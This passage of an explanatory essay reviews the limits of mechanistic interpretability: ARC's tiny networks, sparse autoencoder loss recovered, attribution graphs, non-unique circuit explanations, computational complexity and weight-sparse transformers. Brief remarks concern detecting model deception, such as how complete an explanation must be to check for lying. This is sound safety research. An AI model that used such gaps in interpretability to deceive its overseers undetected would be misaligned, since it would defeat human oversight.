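The second proof takes far less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. The networks are just as accurate as before, so the missing 30 points measure what the explanation does not establish. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

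The main obstacle to a proof is small errors with no visible pattern. Suppose an explanation is wrong by up to 0.1 in each of ten parts of a network, and the right answer leads by 0.5 (the numbers are invented). If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3, too little to change the answer. But unless someone can show that the errors cancel, a proof has to allow for them all pointing the same way. They could then add up to 1, which is more than the lead, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer.

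Yip and colleagues had the same problem with modular addition. Their account of the neurons was off by only 3 to 5 per cent when they checked every input. The best limit on the error they could prove without checking every input was 48 to 70 per cent, because they did not fully understand how the rectangles' errors cancel.

### A network with 432 weights

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and failed.

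ARC has an unusually precise standard for explaining a network: one has to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The easier of ARC's two tests is whether the estimate is at least as close to the true accuracy as one obtained by random sampling with the same amount of computation. The harder test, which defines full understanding, measures surprise in bits. Every fact about the weights that one has to check adds bits, as does anything about the accuracy that remains unexplained. The total should not exceed the number of bits of selection that training used to find the network.

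ARC's smallest worked example has 10 parameters and says which of two numbers is smaller (or, as ARC puts it, second-largest). The explanation requires these checks:

| What has to be checked | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| the signs of 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| which of two coefficients is larger, in 4 regions of the input | 4 |
| that two coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048, in 2 regions | 22 |

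A sign could have been positive or negative, so checking it counts as one bit. An agreement to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total is 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for what training had to select. The same reasoning predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. It takes only a handful of calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

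This approach fails in larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to keep the work manageable.

The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers one at a time, keeps 16 numbers in memory, and reports the position of the second-largest input with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC found that one memory entry tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the latest, and that others track the largest number with one particular input left out. This is a sensible method because, once the largest input is left out, the largest remaining is the second-largest overall. With the inputs 3, 9 and 7, the largest is 9 if one leaves out 3 or 7, but 7 if one leaves out 9. A network that ARC built by hand on this principle was right 99 per cent of the time.

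However, ARC could read only 5 of the 16 memory entries in this way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the small errors in each description grow as the descriptions build on one another. This partial account would count as a success in many interpretability papers, but ARC considers it incomplete because nobody has turned it into a good estimate of how often the network is right. ARC would consider even matching random sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

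The modular addition network has about 227,000 weights, over 500 times as many, yet researchers understand it better in many respects. Its task is highly regular, and they have not held their explanation of it to ARC's standard. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a network is to understand, but language models are likely to be hard by any measure.

### Why 95 per cent recovered can be a poor result

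Researchers cannot try every input to a language model, so they usually report how much of its performance an explanation preserves. They measure performance by the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token. For an SAE, they replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how far the loss rises. They compare this with the loss when they remove the layer's activations entirely:

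loss recovered = (loss with activations removed − loss with SAE) / (loss with activations removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss without the activations is 12.0, and the loss with the SAE is 3.45 (the numbers are invented). The loss recovered is (12.0 − 3.45) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.55 / 9, or 95 per cent.

This percentage is high partly because the baseline, a loss of 12.0, is very poor. A program that gave the same probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so removing the activations makes the model worse than blind guessing. If the baseline were instead 7.5, the loss of a program that uses only word frequencies, the same SAE would recover 90 per cent.

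It is more useful to compare the rise of 0.45 with the differences between models. The rise means that the typical probability of the correct token falls from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent, which may equal the gap between the model and a much smaller one. If so, the SAE could have preserved grammar and common facts while losing everything that made the larger model worth studying. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* notes that GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, already achieves most of GPT-4's performance on this measure. By the participant's rough calculation, an explanation that recovers less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance reduces the model to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation might need to recover 99 per cent to cover the abilities that raise safety concerns.

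Another participant doubts that the threshold is so high. GPT-4's advantage may come from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and a partial explanation could include those. Inserting an approximation also gives later layers unfamiliar input, so the test itself may cause some of the lost performance. These objections are fair, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the explanation covers the crucial places. The same participant accepts that checking a list of features for deception would need about 99.9 per cent.

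Present methods fall well short of fully explaining even single components. One example is an attention head in GPT-2 small that mostly stops the model from repeating words. That description accounts for 77 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text, and a more specific one accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much computing power. The autoencoder covered only one layer, so reconstructing every layer at once would probably have raised the loss further.

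In the same year, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, described the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in one layer's activations. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, but about 65 per cent of them were never active on a large sample of text, leaving around 12 million that were.

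Rare features were the most likely to be missing. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimated that a dictionary would typically need about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, and proportionally fewer for more common concepts. They thought that finding all the features with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude had.

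If the rest of each activation consisted only of rare features, larger dictionaries would eventually capture it. Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from each activation and found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the difference. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from the SAE's own errors or from structure it cannot express as a sum of features, and a larger dictionary of the same kind would not remove that part.

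More recent results are no closer to a complete explanation. The text reader that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built in 2026 missed 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. Even these percentages can overstate how much a method explains, since the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* captured most of the variation but missed most of the true features.

### How many answers attribution graphs explain

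Attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind a single answer, are also far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the quarter does not measure how much of the computation the graphs explain.

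The graphs also depend heavily on their error terms. According to the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a replacement model without these terms predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

Holding attention fixed also leaves unexplained why the model attends to some tokens more than others. Suppose a model answers a question about a contract by copying a date from the third clause. The graph can show that the date came from there, but not why the model attended to that clause rather than the fifth, which may be the most important step. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues partly solved this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by breaking down the attention between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In the example, a feature for "question about a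 deadline" might combine with one for "delivery date". This fills in the missing step for particular prompts, but a general account would have to show which pairs matter on every prompt.

### How fast progress would have to be

ARC argues that understanding networks with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand language models with billions. By its standard, the largest network that researchers can fully explain today has about 32 parameters. A model with 100 billion is about 3 billion times larger. If the limit doubled every year, researchers would reach that size in about 32 years. If it grew tenfold every year, they would need nine or ten. No such trend exists yet, and leading models may be much larger by then.

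The main test for SAEs and similar methods is whether the rise in loss becomes smaller than the difference in loss between one generation of models and the next. Suppose this difference is 0.05 and better methods halve the rise every year, starting from 0.45. After four years the rise would be about 0.03, small enough that the reconstructions could include most of what was new in the latest model. Explaining a model would also have to become cheaper than training it, and researchers would still have to explain how the model computes its features.

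Progress could also come suddenly. ARC regards its analysis of individual networks as a warm-up, and is looking for an algorithm that can estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. If an algorithm worked on the 432-parameter network for reasons that weren't specific to that network, it might soon work on much larger ones. ARC calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic but says it may not be interpretability, since the algorithm could produce accurate estimates without giving people an explanation they could follow.

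## Whether there is a single correct explanation to find

Olah's argument from enumeration needs a complete list of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that hopes of such a list seem to assume a single, objective way to divide a network into features. If several lists were equally good, researchers could draw a conclusion from one complete list that another would contradict. The same problem could arise with circuits and algorithms.

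### Two accounts of one tiny network

Even a network with two neurons can have two explanations. The one below takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The neurons are P and Q (the example is invented):

P = ReLU(x + y)

Q = ReLU(x + y − 0.5)

output = 3P − 4Q

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
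| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe the network in terms of logic, one has to decide which activations count as "on". There are two ways to do this that work:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| P is on | at 1 and 2 | only at 2 |
| P therefore detects | at least one 1 | two 1s |
| Q is on | only at 1.5 | at 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Q therefore detects | two 1s | at least one 1 |

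In both accounts, the network outputs 1 when the "at least one" neuron is on and the "two" neuron is off. Both accounts are correct for every possible input, but they swap the roles of the two neurons.

An experiment inside the network can distinguish account A from account B. When the inputs are 0 and 1, Q's activation is 0.5. Replacing it with 1.5, its value when both inputs are 1, makes the output 3 × 1 − 4 × 1.5 = −3. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and all others count as 0, the network's answer is now 0. Account A predicts this, because Q has switched on. Account B predicts 1, because Q was already on and P is still off. If we treat 0, 1 and 1, 0 as one case, there are 12 ways to give one neuron a value that it takes on a different input. Account A predicts the answer correctly in all 12, and account B in none.

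### Listing every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests always rule out all but one explanation. They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR so that a computer could list every candidate explanation.

They tested two common strategies. Some researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then work out what its neurons compute. Others start with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and look for places in the activations that might hold its intermediate results. They then swap activations between inputs, as in the experiment on P and Q, to check that the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm.

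Neither strategy led to a single answer. In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour, with 45,543 interpretations between them, an average of about 536 each. Starting with algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network. Several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place. Swapping activations rules out some explanations, as it did with account B, but it can leave many others.

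These counts do not show how much the explanations differ in substance. XOR also has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has vastly more inputs, which should rule out more candidate explanations, but it also has far more parts that could be used to build them.

Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. Researchers could stop requiring uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Those who think understanding requires a unique explanation could add stricter criteria, such as simplicity. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several complementary kinds of test.

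### Several circuits for one behaviour

The evidence from language models is mixed. A standard test is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting values. All six were right at least 98.9 per cent of the time, but GPT-2 small needed three attention units for the task and the others needed two. An explanation of one model can therefore be wrong about another that behaves almost identically. Within each of the five models, however, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention units was enough, so the smallest circuit was unique at this level of description.

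Automated searches are less stable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with D. They used a search program that removes connections that seem to have little effect. They ran it on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and it produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, which would normally suggest that the models copy rare tokens by a different method.

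The researchers found no reliable sign of this. Connections that the program had found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits that did the same job. When several routes through a network can carry a signal, small differences in the data can affect which ones the program keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

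*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that different but defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and found that a circuit from one variant worked for another in fewer than half of the pairs. Changing a sentence's grammar may change how a model processes it, whereas replacing common tokens with rare ones may not. When analysis of a single task yields several circuits, they can therefore reflect different mechanisms or the same one.

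Redundancy among the neurons behind a single answer causes a further problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small preprint, tested models on questions that require an intermediate step. In one, the answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz gave 12 chosen neurons the activations they have when the model only has to name the main character, the answer changed to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons and found that 4 were enough to change the answer in one model, and 7 or 8 in two others.

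Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do this alone. That happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs a new test. But the experiment does show that "these 12 neurons produce the answer" can be true even if they are not the only group that matters, or the smallest.

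### Dictionaries that change with size and starting point

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should give a more stable list of parts if networks contain a fixed set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define the ideal list as a unique, complete set of indivisible features. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

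As a dictionary grows, some of its features split. Earlier research had found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits. Other features are new. When Leask and colleagues doubled a dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one. For example, only the larger one had a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed information and not just grouped it differently.

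Features can also merge. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the larger dictionary included combinations such as red circle, because using one feature instead of two reduces the sparsity term in training. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke the "Albert Einstein" feature into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of these parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the second SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so a feature like "Einstein" may contain something its parts do not.

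Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose, and they are unsure whether an ideal list of features exists. Even at a fixed size, the result depends on the random values used to start training. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if it and its counterpart had similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in both the encoder and the decoder.

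| Model | Features in each dictionary | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | about 33,000 | 42% |

For Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35 per cent of features were missing from all of eight further runs. If each dictionary were a random sample from a single true list, and each feature had a 42 per cent chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some features may be harder to find than others, and rarely active features were more likely to lack a counterpart. But many of the features that appeared in only one run had clear meanings, so they were not all noise.

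The design of the SAE also matters. In earlier work on GPT-2, smaller dictionaries of an older design shared more than 90 per cent of their features. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Some of the instability therefore comes from the SAE and is weak evidence about whether the network has a unique set of features. But because larger dictionaries seem to diverge more, the instability is still a problem for anyone who hopes to reach a complete list of features by training ever larger ones.

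### What it costs to find a circuit

Even if we settle on one definition of a good circuit, finding one may take too much computation. A network with 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets to test, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked which searches can be done faster than by testing every subset. They studied networks made only of layers of neurons, which transformers also contain.

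They call a problem intractable if it is NP-hard or harder. No known method can solve every case of such a problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question about a network | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Which circuit, no larger than a set size, gives the same output on this input? | intractable |
| Which circuit, no larger than a set size, gives the same output on every input? | intractable, and probably harder still |
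| How many circuits give the same output? | intractable |
| Which small group of neurons would change the output if someone removed it? | intractable |
| Which neurons respond to these examples and not to those? | tractable |
| Which circuit gives the same output on this input and has at least one neuron it cannot lose? | tractable |

The circuit searches in the first two rows stay intractable for networks with few layers, and so does finding a circuit close to the smallest. The third row matters for uniqueness because it means there is no general shortcut for counting a network's adequate circuits.

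The last row is easy because one can start with the whole network, which gives the right output, and remove neurons until the output changes. The last neuron removed is essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal. With 1,000 neurons in a fixed order, a search that keeps halving the range needs only about ten tests. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think popular search programs, including the one Makou and colleagues used, are better suited to finding circuits like this than minimal ones. That would help explain why their results vary so much.

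The informal argument from complexity lacks proofs like these, but they don't show that trained networks are impossible to explain. A problem is intractable in the worst case if some networks make it hard, and those networks may be very different from the ones that training produces. Engineers routinely solve large cases of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues show that some circuit searches can be translated into one of these. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier, such as redundancy. If thousands of circuits work, a search is more likely to find one of them, though this doesn't help a developer who needs the single correct circuit. Adolfi and colleagues say that the evidence so far is against trained networks having such a structure.

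### Levels, compression and intervention

Having several correct descriptions of the same thing is normal in science. A physicist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure or by the motion of its molecules. Networks can have different descriptions too. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, as machines that move between a fixed number of states. Someone could also describe the same network as a circuit.

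The explanation a researcher finds depends partly on whether it is described in terms of whole components or individual neurons. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components contain much the same parts across examples of a task, but they overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons differ more between tasks, but they also vary between examples of the same task. A researcher may reasonably use both, because they are useful for different questions.

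This reply applies to compatible descriptions. The temperature of a gas follows from the motion of its molecules, so those two accounts cannot conflict, but accounts A and B do because they assign opposite roles to the same neurons. The reply also doesn't make an incomplete dictionary complete.

Compression is one way to rank competing descriptions. By this criterion, the best explanation needs the fewest bits in total to state its parts and describe the data with them. In the example of coloured shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common. One dictionary lists the three colours and three shapes, and another lists the nine combinations.

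| | Six separate features | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per image | 2 | 1 |
| Bits needed to describe an image | log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 |
| Features to define | 6 | 9 |

The sparsity term favours the nine combinations, but compression favours the six separate features, because both dictionaries need the same number of bits per image and the dictionary of six has fewer features to define. This result depends on the data. If all circles were red, all squares blue and all triangles green, a dictionary of three combinations would be the shortest. The result also depends on the language of the description. For example, the network that multiplied by adding exponents looked complicated until researchers renumbered its inputs. The shortest account also may not describe what the network does, since training does not necessarily produce the neatest method. Compression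 gives no reason to prefer account A or account B, because they are equally long.

Intervention does distinguish between the accounts, which is the best argument for making it the main test. An explanation should predict what happens when someone changes the network's activations, as well as what happens on ordinary inputs. Developers who want to correct a model by changing its internal states need such predictions, even for conditions that don't arise in normal use. A supporter of account B could object that the swaps are artificial because the network never outputs −3 in normal use, which would be fair if we only wanted a summary of the network's behaviour.

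The result can depend on which intervention is used. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect either, because the neurons were nearly equally active whatever the question. The model relied on these neurons, but they showed no sign of containing information about any particular city.

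The rules for scoring a circuit also matter. Makou and colleagues measured accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection from a circuit's components than when they kept only the connections the search had selected. Two researchers could therefore both say that their circuit passed an intervention test when they had run very different tests.

### What follows for truth and belief

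An explanation that predicts every output can support claims about outputs. For example, accounts A and B both imply that the tiny network never outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and they differ only in what P and Q represent. The claim that a model never lies is harder to support. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so two explanations could predict every word a model writes and still imply different answers about whether it lies.

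SAEs could produce such a disagreement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Suppose a network represents "true" as (1, 0) and "often repeated" as (0, 1). If every true statement in the data is often repeated and no false one is, the activations are always (1, 1) or (0, 0). A dictionary with the single feature (1, 1) reconstructs them perfectly, and researchers could label that feature "true" or "often repeated" without finding an exception in the data.

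Adding popular myths that the model represents as false would produce the activation (0, 1) and show that there are two features. More examples like the poverty one would not show this, because the model represents the figure of 15 per cent as true and the figure also appears thousands of times in its training data.

Developers don't always need to settle which explanation is correct. Truth probes with different directions can rank statements in nearly the same way, and a developer can use the ranking without knowing which direction the network uses. A conclusion is safer if it holds under every explanation that has passed the tests. For example, if the model believes the answer is 15 under every adequate explanation, the differences between the explanations don't matter for determining what it believes the answer is.

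The existing data might fit both the account that the model believes the answer is 15 and the account that it only represents 15 as what most people say. The tests may have been too weak to decide between them, as with accounts A and B, which looked equally good until someone swapped an activation. Or nothing in the network may settle the matter, as philosophers have argued about beliefs in general. Researchers could not tell which of these is true just from the fact that both accounts fit the data.

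### Findings that would narrow the choice

The most direct experiment would be an intervention for which the surviving explanations predict different results. If a feature means "the model believes 15", suppressing it should change the figure the model uses to calculate a welfare budget. If it means "most people say 15", suppressing it should mainly change the model's answers about public opinion. Researchers would have to write down both predictions before running the experiment, and repeat the test with dictionaries trained from different random starting points.

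Researchers could test whether the SAE features that recur in every run are the ones that matter most by rebuilding a model's activations from those features alone and measuring how much performance drops. A small drop would mean that the runs differ mainly in details the model hardly uses, while a large one would mean that they also differ in important parts of the computation.

Circuit searches need more tests on networks whose mechanisms people already know, like the models that Makou and colleagues trained to follow two rules. A search method that found the known mechanism from many starting points would deserve more trust when it gave a stable answer for an ordinary model. Researchers could also use these networks to measure how quickly the computation needed for a search grows with network size, and so whether the worst-case results apply in practice.

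Two accounts of a model might make the same predictions about every intervention anyone could devise, yet differ on what the model believes. Further experiments could not then show that one was right and the other wrong, and developers would have to base their safety claims on the predictions the accounts share.

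## Why some networks are easier to interpret than others

Some networks have far fewer plausible competing explanations than others, and the modular addition network showed that size alone doesn't account for the difference. The difference also depends on how many features share the same space, how densely the parts connect, and what the network had to learn. Developers can control only some of these factors.

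### How crowded the network is

Superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, is easiest to study when researchers choose the features themselves. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number stands for a feature. It is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If x is the list, the network computes

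h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has fewer entries than x. Each column of W is the direction that the network gives to one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, multiplied by a number for how much that feature matters.

In one test, the network had five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

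The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Let p be the chance that each feature is present, and suppose both matter equally. If the network keeps one feature, its best output for the other is that feature's average value, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both, it makes no error when only one is present. When both are present, they partly cancel, and the expected error is p²/3.

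| Chance that each feature is present | Error if the network keeps one | Error if both share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If one feature matters a tenth as much as the other, sharing is better only below 16 per cent. The best arrangement therefore changes abruptly as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of rarity and importance, and the arrangement the networks learned also changed abruptly.

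Later theory has qualified this result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments show the arrangements training reached, which may not be the best ones. It also describes a model in which the shape of each feature's distribution affects whether sharing is worthwhile, so rarity is not always the right criterion. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that store every feature from those that store more features than they have dimensions but still lose some. This matters for interpretability because no method can read a feature the network has dropped.

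Making a network wider does not by itself reduce the crowding. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. Developers can instead limit how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina did this in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), using small language models trained on children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active keep their values for any token.

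In a test of interpretability, a language model described each of 100 neurons and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary network with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. An ordinary network of the same width scored 66.7 per cent, so the limit on activity accounted for most of the improvement.

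The researchers then trained an ordinary layer with only 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the compressed layer drew mainly on about 150 of the original ones. One compressed neuron combined original neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". This is good evidence that compression turns readable neurons into unreadable ones. Avoiding compression had a moderate drawback, since the sparse network needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. But the model covers little beyond simple stories, and features for world knowledge or abstract reasoning may be harder to separate.

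In large models, most neurons look like the compressed ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with random dictionary features and found the neurons much harder to interpret, because they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. The two findings are compatible, because an answer can depend on only a few neurons even if each also responds in unrelated contexts.

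### How densely the parts connect

A network's connections can be hard to interpret even when its features are clear. Because feature directions overlap, a component that reads one feature can also receive a signal from an unrelated one. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic researchers, interference weights can link components that never interact on real data, and so suggest a role that doesn't exist.

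In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) dealt with this by training transformers on Python code with most of the connections removed. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many places.

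The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a search program removed as many parts of the network as it could without losing accuracy, replacing each with its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit from the full network severely damaged performance.

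The circuit that closes quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention unit uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text. The model closes with a double mark if the copied value is positive, as it is after `print("hello`, and with a single mark if it is negative.

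A second circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and closes two if the average is high enough. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar method. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a circuit's small size. However, the researchers had chosen these circuits because they looked simple.

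Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, which Gao calls a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

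Because sparse models take so much compute to train, Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. Developers could build a sparse counterpart for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, without explaining the whole model.

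Two follow-ups in 2026 tested how far to trust these results. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits in two-layer models, but found that the search program can produce circuits the model doesn't use. Drori used the program to search for a circuit that continues a sentence with "when" if the person named is female and with "is" if he is male. The task is nonsense, but the program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

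Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it cannot have been choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second person, as many of the circuits did. Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training, and says that replacing removed parts with zeros instead of averages may have made the problem worse. Korznikov and colleagues also used zeros when they found circuits of about 12 neurons in their story model, so those circuits may have the same fault.

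Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it under the rule reduces that rise to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75 per cent of the effect, leave little effect elsewhere and apply to no more than half of the text.

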